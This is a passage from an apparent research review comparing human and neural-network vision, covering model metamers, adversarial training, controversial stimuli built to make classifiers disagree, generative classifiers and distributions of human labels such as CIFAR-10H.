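For all ten networks, people recognised fewer of the metamers made from later stages, and their accuracy was close to chance at the final stage. Chance was about 6%, since there were 16 options. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people had correctly named about 89% of ordinary photographs. The networks labelled their own metamers correctly, as the method requires. For every network, the gap between human and network accuracy depended on the stage, and this effect was statistically significant.

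Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers to them had no reliable pattern. For example, people who failed to see a dog did not agree on another animal. This differs from the digits that people read as a new digit. The labelling oracle would return ⊥ for most of these metamers, but participants could not choose "none of these".

Several changes that might have made the networks more human did not make their late-stage metamers recognisable to people. Four networks tested later had learned without category labels, mostly by giving similar activations to different crops of the same picture. Some of them had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition still approached chance by the final stages. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help. Nor did a high score on Brain-Score, a leaderboard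 for resemblance to primate brains. The first experiment included the networks then ranked first, second and fourth on it. Two speech networks gave the same result when 20 people listened to their metamers and tried to pick the word from a list of 793.

### Other networks fail on the same images

To test whether these results reflect a way of recognizing images that networks share and people lack, Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks generally could not correctly label late-stage metamers from the standard ResNet50. Across 219 stages from all the vision networks, the metamers that people found hard to name were largely the ones that other networks also mislabeled.

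Each network seems to ignore some things that neither people nor other networks ignore, which makes a simple division between people and machines unlikely. Feather and colleagues call these invariances idiosyncratic. The 2019 paper had already found that people and other networks began to fail at roughly the same depth.

People might have idiosyncratic invariances too, in which case one person's metamers would be meaningless to another. Researchers cannot currently test this with the method used on networks, because it would require a full record of a brain's activations. Feather and colleagues doubt that people have such invariances, because certain changes to a network's training or design greatly reduce them. This shows that a recognition system can work with fewer idiosyncratic invariances, but it is only indirect evidence about people.

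### Metamers of robust models

Adversarial training was one of the changes that made metamers easier for people to recognise. Feather and colleagues tested three robust versions of ResNet50 and two of AlexNet, with 20 participants for each architecture. In all five cases, people recognised the robust network's metamers significantly more often than the standard network's. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Feather and colleagues also point out that the 16-way choice makes performance look better than it is, since people can beat chance even on badly distorted images.

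Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, found a larger difference with easier questions. They call model metamers "identically represented inputs". In one survey, people saw a metamer and chose whether it looked more like the photograph or the noise the search had started from. In the other, they matched each metamer to one of three photographs, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The robust networks were trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet.

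| Network | Looks more like the photograph: standard | Looks more like the photograph: robust | Matched to the right photograph: standard | Matched to the right photograph: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.2% | 96.0% | 38.6% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.2% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, InceptionV3 | 0.2% | 82.0% | 38.4% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 9.8% | 98.7% | 42.4% | 97.6% |
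| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.0% | 93.2% | 33.3% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 5.3% | 99.5% | 38.4% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.0% | 95.5% | 34.0% | 91.8% |

For most of the standard networks, people almost always said the metamer looked more like noise than like the photograph. They also did little better than guessing when they matched it to one of three photographs, although a trace of the right colours might have been enough to find the match. The high scores for robust networks don't mean people could name the objects, because the metamer only had to look more like a photograph than like noise, and the three photographs were often very different from one another. When Nanda and colleagues chose three similar ImageNet photographs, however, people still matched 88% to 97% of the robust networks' metamers correctly.

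The robust VGG16 on CIFAR-10 did much worse than the others, so the benefit of adversarial training depends on the network's design. The benefit also depends on more than how robust the network becomes. Across 26 vision models, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and the recognisability of final-stage metamers, but this mostly reflected the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, most from RobustBench, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

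One modified version of AlexNet filters out fine detail before shrinking its internal maps, which prevents false patterns from appearing. Another begins with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex and adds noise during training. The two were about equally robust, and both were more robust than the ordinary AlexNet. But people recognised the first network's metamers much more often than the second's, mainly those from intermediate stages.

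### Many metamers for every photograph

A late stage of a model discards so much information that one photograph may have an enormous number of metamers, and an experiment can show people only a few. The results may therefore depend on how the program chooses which ones to show. A search biased toward smooth images might find a recognisable dog, while another might find static that produces matching activations.

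Nanda and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions. They wrote the goal of the search as

‖g(xₜ) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(xₜ)‖ + λR(x)

where g gives the network's activations, xₜ is the photograph and x is the image that the program adjusts. The first part is the mismatch. The second part, R, is a regulariser, an extra goal that steers the search towards some kinds of image, and λ sets its weight.

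Nanda and colleagues compared metamers generated without a regulariser (R = 0) and with two different regularisers. Without one, a standard ResNet50's metamers looked like the starting noise. With a "human-leaning" regulariser, which discourages noisy detail, they showed some of the photograph's colour patterns. A robust ResNet50's metamers resembled the photograph in both cases. An adversarial regulariser pushed the image as far as possible from the photograph according to LPIPS, the learned measure of visual similarity. With this regulariser, even the robust network's metamers looked nothing like the photograph. The choice of starting noise made no significant difference to the measurements.

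Feather and colleagues also tried a regulariser that favours smooth images. It made the standard AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than those of a robust AlexNet. Optimising for smoothness as well also tended to make the activations match less closely. At the strongest setting, only 2 of 400 images made from the first stage passed the checks. In a separate laboratory test with ten participants, Feather and colleagues compared two search algorithms. The algorithms produced metamers that looked different, but participants recognised them about equally well.

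The metamers found depend on the search method, but they are still evidence that standard networks do not share human invariances. If a network shared human invariances, people could recognise all of its metamers, so even one that they clearly cannot recognise is evidence against this. A recognisable metamer, including one found with a regulariser, is not evidence that the network shares human invariances, because every photograph is a metamer of itself.

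The robust networks also fail by the same standard, since the adversarial search finds unrecognisable metamers for them. Their better scores show that an ordinary search from noise tends to reach recognisable images for them. Nanda and colleagues recommend searching without a regulariser when comparing networks. This is sensible because it treats every network alike, but it still samples only the metamers that are easy to reach from noise.

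Feather and colleagues accept that their search might sample some networks' idiosyncratic metamers more often than others', though they know of no reason to think so. The adversarial images are a reason to think so, because they show that robust networks also have unrecognisable metamers, which the ordinary search usually misses. Gaziv and colleagues found that changes guided by a robust network add features that people recognise, so a search guided by such a network may tend to turn noise into a recognisable dog even if a pattern of static would have matched equally well. Adversarial training may therefore have changed both which metamers exist and which ones the search finds, and the recognition scores cannot separate the two effects.

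Nanda and colleagues also used LPIPS in place of people to compare many more networks, although tiny changes to an image can distort its scores. They concluded that the most human-like invariances came from networks that had shortcut connections between layers and were trained adversarially without category labels. In their surveys, LPIPS ranked the robust CIFAR-10 networks in the same order as people did, but not the ImageNet ones. The difference between standard and robust networks is secure because people judged it directly, but the finer ranking is less certain.

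### Matching several networks at once

If unrecognisable metamers come from the quirks of individual networks, matching several networks at once should remove many of them, because an image that exploits one network's quirk will usually not match the activations of the others. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* with a program that switches to a different network every ten steps and matches activations at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

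At the last of these stages, metamers from a single network were unrecognisable, as in the earlier studies. Metamers from a group of four standard convolutional networks were recognisable, as were those from a group of three robust convolutional networks. Groups of standard transformers, which are self-attention networks, produced metamers that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Those from groups of robust transformers looked natural, but other networks often mislabelled them.

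Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with about 25 other networks, not people. On average, these networks correctly labelled 48% of the early-stage metamers, 55% of the middle-stage and 42% of the late-stage. In most of the team's previous experiments, the late-stage figure was below 20%.

They relied on the correlation that Feather and colleagues had found between recognition by people and by other networks, but that correlation came from metamers matched to one network at a time. Similar networks might recognise images fitted to four convolutional networks for reasons unrelated to human perception. The robust transformers' images show the opposite failure, since they look natural but networks mislabel them. The example pictures support the claim that some late-stage ensemble metamers are recognisable, but only an experiment with people could show how many.

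Even if people recognised every metamer generated jointly for ResNet50 and the other networks, ResNet50 itself would be no more human-like, because it would still have all the unrecognisable metamers it had on its own. The other networks act rather like a regulariser, ruling out images that would be metamers for ResNet50 alone. Convolutional networks may share human-like invariances and differ mainly in their other invariances, which would fit the finding that networks often fail to recognise each other's metamers.

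### Starting from what a person notices

All these searches look for images that are equivalent for a network and then test them on people. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, tried to map which images are equivalent for a person. Their program starts from a photograph and changes it in a direction defined by a network. It generates new images during the experiment, making the change smaller if the participant noticed the last one and larger if not.

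Eight people took part. In each trial, they saw the photograph and the altered version for 200 milliseconds each, in random order, followed by a third image identical to one of them. They had to say which one it matched. The images appeared 4, 8 or 12 degrees away from where participants were looking. This is the traditional test of whether people can tell two images apart, and it doesn't require them to name an object.

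The network was a ResNet50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Kamao and colleagues recorded how strongly each pair of features occurred together over the whole image at three of its layers. This summary keeps texture but discards position. From 1,000 photographs, they extracted the three most important independent ways these summaries vary at each layer. One unit in the table is one standard deviation of that variation among the photographs. Each figure is the average change at which people answered correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

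| Layer | 4 degrees | 8 degrees | 12 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| Middle | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Late | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

People missed very large changes in the first layer's summary but noticed small ones in the late layer's. The raw units are not fully comparable between layers, so Kamao and colleagues also measured how much the pixels had changed when people began to notice, and how much the images differed on three measures of visual similarity. All of these measures gave the same overall pattern, and the researchers concluded that the first layer was the least aligned with human vision.

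This result need not conflict with that of Feather and colleagues, who found the largest discrepancies at late stages, because the two experiments measure opposite faults. Kamao and colleagues found changes that strongly affect the network's first layer but that people don't notice, so the layer is too sensitive by human standards. In Feather and colleagues' experiment, changes that people notice at once had little effect on the network's late stages, so those stages are too invariant. An early layer can easily be too sensitive without being too invariant. It discards so little information that its metamers are almost copies of the photograph, and people easily recognise them.

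The experiment also covers only a small part of what people might find equivalent. It used the same few directions, all derived from the network, for every photograph. Kamao and colleagues acknowledge that this may work poorly for early vision if what people notice at that stage depends strongly on the image.

### Two effects of adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise, which suggests that it brings the network's invariances closer to people's. In the digit experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, however, adversarially trained networks were more likely to keep the old label when people saw a new digit. Both results can hold for the same network because matching activations is a much stricter condition than matching labels.

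Suppose a network gives a handwritten 3 a probability of 95% for "3" and 2% for "5". Someone redraws it as a 5, and the probabilities become 55% and 40%. The network still labels the digit "3", so it disagrees with people, who see a 5. But its output has changed a great deal, so the redrawn digit is not a metamer of the original, even at the network's last stage. A search for metamers of the original would never return it. A network could therefore mislabel many redrawn digits even if people could recognise all of its metamers.

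Distance from the original also matters, as it did in Tausani and colleagues' experiment with photographs. A metamer search starts from noise, far outside the region where adversarial training keeps the label constant. If the robust network depends more on human-like features at that distance, the search must add some of those features to the image before the network's activations match those for the original.

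The reverse does not hold either. As Feather and colleagues explain, a robust network gives the same label to images that people cannot tell apart, whereas recognisable metamers require people to give the same label to images that the network cannot tell apart. A network can meet either condition without meeting the other, which is why the two modified versions of AlexNet could be equally robust and still differ so much in how recognisable their metamers were.

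The size of the budget probably matters too. One of the robust ResNet50s had an ℓ2 budget of 3, well below the size at which Gaziv and colleagues' changes began to steer people towards a target. Adversarial training will therefore seldom have taught this network to ignore changes that alter people's labels, whereas the largest digit budgets allowed many such changes. Budget size cannot be the whole explanation, because even small budgets made digit networks agree with people less often. A direct test would measure both effects in networks that differ only in training budget.

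## Images built to make two models disagree

A metamer search uses one model, but a program can also search for an image that two models confidently label differently, such as a digit that one labels 7 and the other labels 3. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) showed people many such images in *Controversial Stimuli*. A person can't agree with both models about the same image, so each answer counts against at least one model.

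Ordinary test images are much less useful for comparing good models. The nine digit classifiers that Golan and colleagues compared misread between 0.24% and 3.21% of the MNIST test digits, so on most digits they all give the answer people give. As Kriegeskorte explains in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, researchers can't tell from such results which model works the way the brain does. The 2019 paper gives the example of a network that separates pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, which works because owners use phones and wildlife photographers use professional equipment. The network would match people on ordinary photographs while relying on something people never notice.

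### Scoring a disagreement

For models A and B and two labels a and b, Golan and colleagues gave each image x this score:

c(x) = min { p_A(a | x), 1 − p_A(b | x), p_B(b | x), 1 − p_B(a | x) }

Here p_A(a | x) is the probability that model A gives to label a. Suppose that model A gives an image a 95% probability of being a "7" and 10% of being a "3", while model B gives it 80% for "3" and 5% for "7". The score is the smallest of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, which is 0.80. The researchers required a score of at least 0.75.

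Model A's two probabilities add up to 105% because the researchers changed the outputs to give each label its own yes-or-no probability. A model could then report two digits in one image, or none, as people can.

The program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score. It fails if both models put the boundary between 3s and 7s in the same place, because then no image can make them disagree. The formula has no perturbation budget. An ordinary attack relies on the assumption that people would give the altered image its original label, but this method doesn't need that assumption because people label the finished image.

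### Digits and small photographs

Six of the nine digit models were discriminative, meaning they learn only to map images to labels. Two of these were robust models, one with a budget of 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm and one with a budget of 2 in the ℓ2 norm. The other three models score how well each digit accounts for the image. ABS, which Tramèr and colleagues also tested, has a generative model for each digit. The Gaussian model compares the image with stored training digits, pixel by pixel. The last, a version of CapsuleNet, reconstructs the image as each digit in turn and gives the highest score to the digit with the smallest error.

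Thirty people rated 720 controversial images (20 for each pair of models) and 100 ordinary digits. For every image, they rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present, from 0% to 100%, and could give all ten a zero. The table shows the average correlation between a person's ratings and a model's probabilities.

| Digit model | Controversial images | Ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| Small VGG | 0.43 | 0.92 |
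| Small VGG, also trained on non-digits | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| CapsuleNet | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Robust, ℓ∞ | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Robust, ℓ2 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| CapsuleNet, by redrawing | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| ABS | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The two generative models predicted people's judgments best on the controversial images and worst on the ordinary ones. Across all the images, ABS ranked first, but every model fell below the noise ceiling.

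Images built to make two standard networks disagree usually looked like nothing recognizable, so both networks were wrong. Even the network trained with letters, scrambled digits and scraps of photographs as examples of non-digits classified them as digits with high confidence. Images built to make a discriminative network disagree with ABS, the Gaussian model or the redrawing model were almost always readable digits, and the digit matched the label given by the second model.

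Golan and colleagues looked for other reasons for ABS's success. ABS has a separate network for each digit, but giving small VGG ten separate networks did not help. Neither did building a digit classifier on a network trained on photographs. ABS also kept its lead when the program started from real digits instead of noise. The researchers judged these extra images by eye, without new participants.

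ABS had done badly in the digit experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, where it gave people's new label to only 14% to 18% of the digits altered in the ℓ∞ norm. Those experiments and the 2019 one test different abilities. Tramèr's relabelled digits were all readable, and the experiments tested which digit a model would report. In the 2019 experiment, 15 of the 36 pairs combined two discriminative networks, and many of the resulting images showed no digit. A model could score well on those images by giving every digit a low probability. ABS may be good at rejecting static but still place the boundary between a 3 and a 5 differently from people.

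For CIFAR-10, Golan and colleagues replaced ABS, which reportedly fails on photographs, with a hybrid called the Joint Energy Model, or JEM. An ordinary network gives each class a score, and only the differences between the scores affect the label. Adding 5 to all ten scores changes nothing. JEM also uses their overall size, as a measure of how plausible the image is:

plausibility of x = log [ sum over y of exp(score of class y) ]

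JEM is trained both to label images and to assign higher plausibility to real photographs. The version in the experiment, JEM-20, adjusts its input in 20 small steps to make it more plausible before labelling it.

Sixty people took part, in two groups of 30. Each group rated 60 ordinary photographs and its own set of 420 controversial images.

| CIFAR-10 model | Controversial images | Ordinary photographs |
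|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Wide-ResNet | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Robust, ℓ∞ (8/255) | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Robust, ℓ2 (1.0) | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Gaussian | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| JEM-20 | 0.35 | 0.83 |

JEM-20 predicted people's judgments best overall, but its lead over the two robust networks came from the ordinary photographs. On the controversial images alone, it was not significantly better than they were. The best evidence for generative training is the comparison with Wide-ResNet, which has the same design as JEM but scored less than half as much on the controversial images. Even that comparison is flawed, because Wide-ResNet labelled each image directly, without the 20 refining steps.

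Kriegeskorte now says that purely discriminative models could not explain people's judgements, and that generative computations play an important part in recognition. The digit results fit this view better than the CIFAR-10 results, in which robust networks, which are purely discriminative, did about as well as JEM-20 on the images built to separate the models.

The instructions may also have affected the CIFAR-10 scores. In pilot runs, some people scored every image that wasn't a natural photograph zero on every category. Golan and colleagues therefore told participants that each image contained a hint of at least one category, and promised a five-dollar bonus to those who did well on the hardest images. People who would otherwise have answered ⊥ had to find a resemblance to at least one category.

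### When both models are robust

When Golan and colleagues built images to make a standard model and a robust one disagree, people tended to agree with the robust one. Reznik and colleagues point out that pairs of robust models often produced images that people could not recognise.

The search method suggests why. A faint pattern that people can't see is enough to make a standard network label an image confidently, so most of the visible change is there to get the intended output from the robust network. If both networks are robust, drawing a clear horse will probably raise the probability of "horse" in both, which lowers the score. The program has to find images on which the two networks differ, and because it can set every pixel freely, those images may look nothing like an object.

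Reznik and colleagues consider these failures a less direct test of category boundaries. A classifier trained to tell horses from cats doesn't necessarily learn to tell horses from static. To compare where people and models draw the boundary between two categories, an experimenter needs images that people can sort into those categories.

### Searching with an image generator

Reznik and colleagues generated every candidate image with BigGAN, a network that produces pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a choice of class into a picture. The search program adjusted those 128 numbers and two more, which set the mixture of the two target classes. Every image it found contained something like an object, although some were ambiguous or hard to describe.

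The four classifiers were ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, which are convolutional, and ViT-B and Swin-L, which are transformers. All four had adversarial training on ImageNet at 4/255. For two classifiers θ and φ with target labels A and B, the program minimised

L = −log f_θ(A | x) − log f_φ(B | x)

where f_θ(A | x) is the probability that classifier θ gives to label A, out of all thousand ImageNet labels. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, L is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. If the second probability drops to 0.01, L rises to 4.71. One confident classifier therefore can't make up for an unconvinced one.

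The program used an evolutionary method that tried 22 sets of numbers at a time, shifted towards the sets with the lowest L, and repeated this up to 500 times. Unlike the 2019 search on CIFAR-10, it needed only the classifiers' output probabilities and no access to their inner workings.

The labels came from four animal classes (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four vehicle classes (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). Combining the 56 ordered pairs of classes with the six pairs of classifiers gave 336 combinations. For each one, the researchers ran the search eight times and kept the three best images, which made 1,008 in all. Only 17 images needed extra searches, so strong disagreements between robust models were easy to find.

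Sixty people then chose between the two target labels, with no time limit, until every image had ten judgements. They didn't know that the labels came from two opposing models.

### Scores that had to average 50%

The first results cover each classifier on the 504 images that the program built to make it disagree with another classifier. The last column is the signed-rank cosine similarity, which gives more weight to confident answers.

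| Classifier | Matched people's choice | Signed-rank similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | 0.074 |
| ViT-B | 48.6% | 0.021 |

The majority choice of the other nine people matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers' scores averaged only 50%, but the design fixes that average, so it isn't evidence that robust models' labels are unrelated to people's. Each image comes with two labels from two different classifiers, and every answer matches exactly one of them. Since each classifier appears in the same number of images, the four scores have to average 50%.

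For the same reason, at most one classifier could have come close to 86%. Even if two classifiers had agreed with people that well on images involving the other classifiers, each human answer to an image made to split those two could have matched at most one of them.

Reznik and colleagues showed that the division of answers between the classifiers was not fixed in advance. They simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, with enough randomness to reproduce the real participants' noise ceiling. That classifier matched the simulated participants 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. The other three must have averaged about 38%.

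No classifier came out ahead like this with the real participants. The most uneven split between two classifiers was 57.9% to 42.1%, and none of the six pairs differed significantly from an even split. A classifier with human category boundaries should have come out clearly ahead of the other three, so the experiment is good evidence that none of the four had them. It doesn't show how often robust models disagree with people in general, because the program picked images to make two models disagree.

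Reznik and colleagues also report that agreement stayed near 50% even where people's answers were clearest. It ranged from 45.3% to 54.5% on images that all ten people labelled the same way, and from 48.0% to 52.6% for answers that people marked as certain. Each answer in these subsets still matches exactly one of two classifiers, so the figures show only that no classifier had a clear lead on these cases.

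The signed-rank scores can vary more because they also depend on how confident each classifier was. They were significantly above zero for the two convolutional networks, so these networks' responses corresponded weakly to people's.

### Images aimed at other models

Classifiers that weren't used to make an image provide better evidence about alignment, because they could match people on every image or on none. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four classifiers on images built to make the other three disagree, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%.

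They also tested 17 other robust ImageNet models from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. The models' agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, against a lower noise ceiling of 85.9%. The average was 67.3%, about what a model would score by giving a person's answer on a third of the trials and guessing on the rest. Pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time, so these models disagreed with people more often than people disagreed with each other. Pairs of models agreed only 67.2% of the time, about as often as a model agreed with a person.

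This fits the earlier finding that each network has its own invariances. A model's labels can therefore match human labels fairly well on images aimed at other models, even if the model fails badly on images aimed at it.

The 17 models ranged from 39% to 61% in accuracy under AutoAttack, but the more robust ones did not reliably agree with people more often. Neither did the larger models or those with higher accuracy on unaltered images. A comparison of only 17 models could easily have missed a moderate relationship, so this is weak evidence that none exists, though it does show that a high leaderboard rank does not guarantee agreement with people.

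All 21 classifiers were adversarially trained, so the experiment can't show whether standard networks would have done better or worse on these images, or whether adversarial training made the models' judgments more or less like people's.

### Two labels and one generator

Participants had to choose one of two labels and could not answer "neither". Someone who saw a vague bluish shape could pick "indigo bird" over "garbage truck" by colour alone, and most other people would probably do the same. Close agreement therefore does not prove that participants recognised an object. The confidence ratings help somewhat, because participants could mark an answer as a guess.

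The models were also restricted to the two labels. The researchers used whichever of the two a model scored higher, even if another of the thousand ImageNet labels had the top score. For the 17 additional models, "lion" might mean only that "container ship" scored even lower.

The eight classes are a tiny part of ImageNet, and most pairs, such as a frog and a race car, are easy to tell apart in real photographs. People might agree less about two breeds of dog. All the images also came from one generator, which can produce only some of the images that people would find meaningful. The study used models with a single norm and budget, so the result may not hold for other norms or budgets.

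Another difficulty is that the search could target a model but not a person, so the targeted models' scores have no human equivalent. Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that each person's visual system may have its own adversarial weaknesses. If an experimenter could optimise images against one participant, that participant might also agree with other people only half the time. The comparison with the 17 untargeted models is fairer because the program targeted neither those models nor any individual person.

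### Sharing features without sharing boundaries

Reznik and colleagues argue that a model can respond to many of the features that people use and still switch labels at a different point than people do. The low agreement may therefore be compatible with evidence that robust models resemble people, such as the image changes that Gaziv and colleagues used to steer what people reported.

Adversarial training also has little direct influence on where most of the boundary lies, because it trains the model only on images within the small region that the budget allows around each training photograph. With a budget of 4/255, a change to an ImageNet photograph can have an ℓ2 norm of at most 6.1, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart, so over 90% of the straight line between them lies outside both regions. The controversial images were not restricted to these regions. The models can therefore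 be as robust as their benchmark scores indicate and still disagree with people about many images that people find easy to sort.

### Classifiers that generate

Reznik and colleagues suggest a possible remedy, which is to train a model on what each category looks like so that its training also covers images unlike the photographs. They cite the 2019 results and a study of much larger generative models.

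*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) turned text-to-image models into classifiers. For the diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion, the method adds noise to a picture and has the model remove it once for each label, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The method picks the label whose reconstruction is closest to the original picture. A third model, Parti, directly calculates how probable the picture is given each prompt.

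They tested the three models on the 17 sets of distorted images in the model-vs-human benchmark. The cue-conflict images mix one object's shape with another's texture. Among a classifier's answers that match either the shape or the texture, the share that match the shape is its shape bias. The three models scored 92% to 99%, close to the human average of 96%. Imagen also had the highest error consistency with people that anyone had reported for this benchmark.

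*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for Imagen's scores. Jaini and colleagues had shrunk Imagen's input pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Wolff and colleagues did the same to the inputs of OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that matches pictures with captions, and also tried blurring them. They did not retrain the model.

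| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 by 64 | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

Blurring the images raised OpenCLIP's error consistency with humans above Imagen's. Wolff and colleagues think blurring helps because people in the benchmark saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, when human vision is less sensitive to fine detail. The best blur roughly matched that loss of sensitivity. It also lowered the model's accuracy to the human level, which allows a higher error consistency and may account for part of the gain.

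The evidence that generative classifiers make human-like errors was already thin. It depended on Imagen alone, because Stable Diffusion and Parti were no more consistent with people than the unblurred OpenCLIP was. Shape bias is harder to attribute to low resolution, since Stable Diffusion received images of 512 by 512 pixels and Parti 256 by 256, and both still followed shape over 90% of the time. But the prompt also affects shape bias. A version of CLIP tested by Jaini and colleagues had a shape bias of 57% with the usual 80 prompts and 80% with the single prompt they used for the generative models.

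These large models differ from ordinary classifiers in design, size and training data as well as in having learned to generate. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, removed those differences by training 11 versions of JEM that varied only in a weight α:

training goal = α × (plausibility of real images) + (1 − α) × (correct labels)

The formula omits a factor that keeps the two parts at a similar scale. On six comparisons with people, including error consistency and shape bias, the best value of α was between 0.3 and 0.8. Adding some generative training to a purely discriminative network brought it closer to people on all six. This finding is more useful than the failure of the purely generative version, which means little for the tests that involve naming objects because that network (α = 1) never learns any labels. The hybrids still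 had lower error consistency than Imagen and Stable Diffusion.

Neither of the 2026 studies of generative training and blurring used controversial stimuli. Their benchmarks use fixed sets of images, which may miss failures that appear only when a program targets a particular model. Reznik and colleagues say generative classifiers still need testing at the scale of ImageNet. They published their images and all 10,080 judgements, so researchers could score a generative classifier or a vision-language model on them without recruiting participants. Making images that target such a model would require a new search and new participants.

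## Images on which people disagree with each other

In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, pairs of people disagreed nearly one time in five, even though they could choose between only two labels for each image. A researcher scoring a model on an image that people label differently can use the majority answer as the label, discard the image, or keep the whole distribution of answers as the label.

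Take again the altered digit that six out of ten people read as a 5 and four read as a 3. To score a model against all ten answers, the researcher can use cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = − sum over labels of p(label) × log q(label)

Here p is the share of people who chose a label and q is the probability the model assigned to it. Lower scores are better. The table compares three models under each rule.

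| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "5" | 99% | 60% | 45% |
| Probability of "3" | 1% | 40% | 55% |
| Score with the majority label | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Score if the image is discarded | None | None | None |
| Cross-entropy with the majority label | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Cross-entropy with all ten answers | 1.85 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The majority rule gives models A and B the same credit, and cross-entropy with the majority label favours A. A does worst by a wide margin when the models are scored against all ten answers, because it gave almost no probability to an answer that four people chose. Model C nearly matches the distribution of people's answers but counts as wrong under the majority rule.

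The lowest possible cross-entropy for this image is 0.67, which B reaches by matching people's shares exactly. Subtracting this minimum from each cross-entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. It is 1.18 for A and 0.05 for C.

Discarding the image avoids having to settle its label, but it removes the kind of image that reveals A's overconfidence. It can also change scores substantially, as it did in the audit of CIFAR-10 failures.

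Keeping the full distribution of answers also has problems. A few votes give only a rough estimate of it. If six out of ten people answer "5", the share of all people who would read the image as a 5 could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Cross-entropy is also sensitive to stray answers. If one person in ten clicks "8" by accident and the model gave "8" a probability of 0.01%, that click alone adds 0.92 to the score.

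### Fifty answers for every photograph

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, the best-known collection of distributions of human labels, which covers the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The researchers recruited 2,571 people online, who each sorted 200 unaltered photographs into the ten classes with no time limit. The labels surrounded the picture, and their positions differed between participants. An obvious picture appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers removed the 14 people who scored below 75% on them. That left 511,400 answers, or about 51 for each image.

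Most of the disagreement came from about 30% of the photographs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used the same answers to score how uncertain each label was, and more than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. As models became more accurate, the images they still got wrong tended to have more uncertain labels.

Peterson and colleagues took eight networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further on either the test labels or the distribution of labels people gave each image. They evaluated the networks on images held out from this training. For one network, VGG, the cross-entropy with people's answers was 0.54 after training on the test labels and 0.34 after training on the distributions. Training on the average distribution for each class, so that every cat image had the same one, gave 0.42. The networks had therefore learned something about which individual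 images people disagree on, as well as which classes people tend to confuse.

The paper's attacks don't fully support its title. In a single-step attack, which moves every pixel once in the direction that raises the loss, the eight networks had an average accuracy of about 21% when trained on test labels and 25% when trained on human distributions. Training on human distributions improved accuracy for five networks, reduced it for two and made no difference for one. An attack that repeats the step many times reduced accuracy to 0% with test labels and 1% with human distributions. Peterson and colleagues point out that the loss rose more slowly for networks trained on human distributions. But they measured this loss against the test label, and a network that is less sure of its wrong answers has a lower loss even if it makes as many mistakes.

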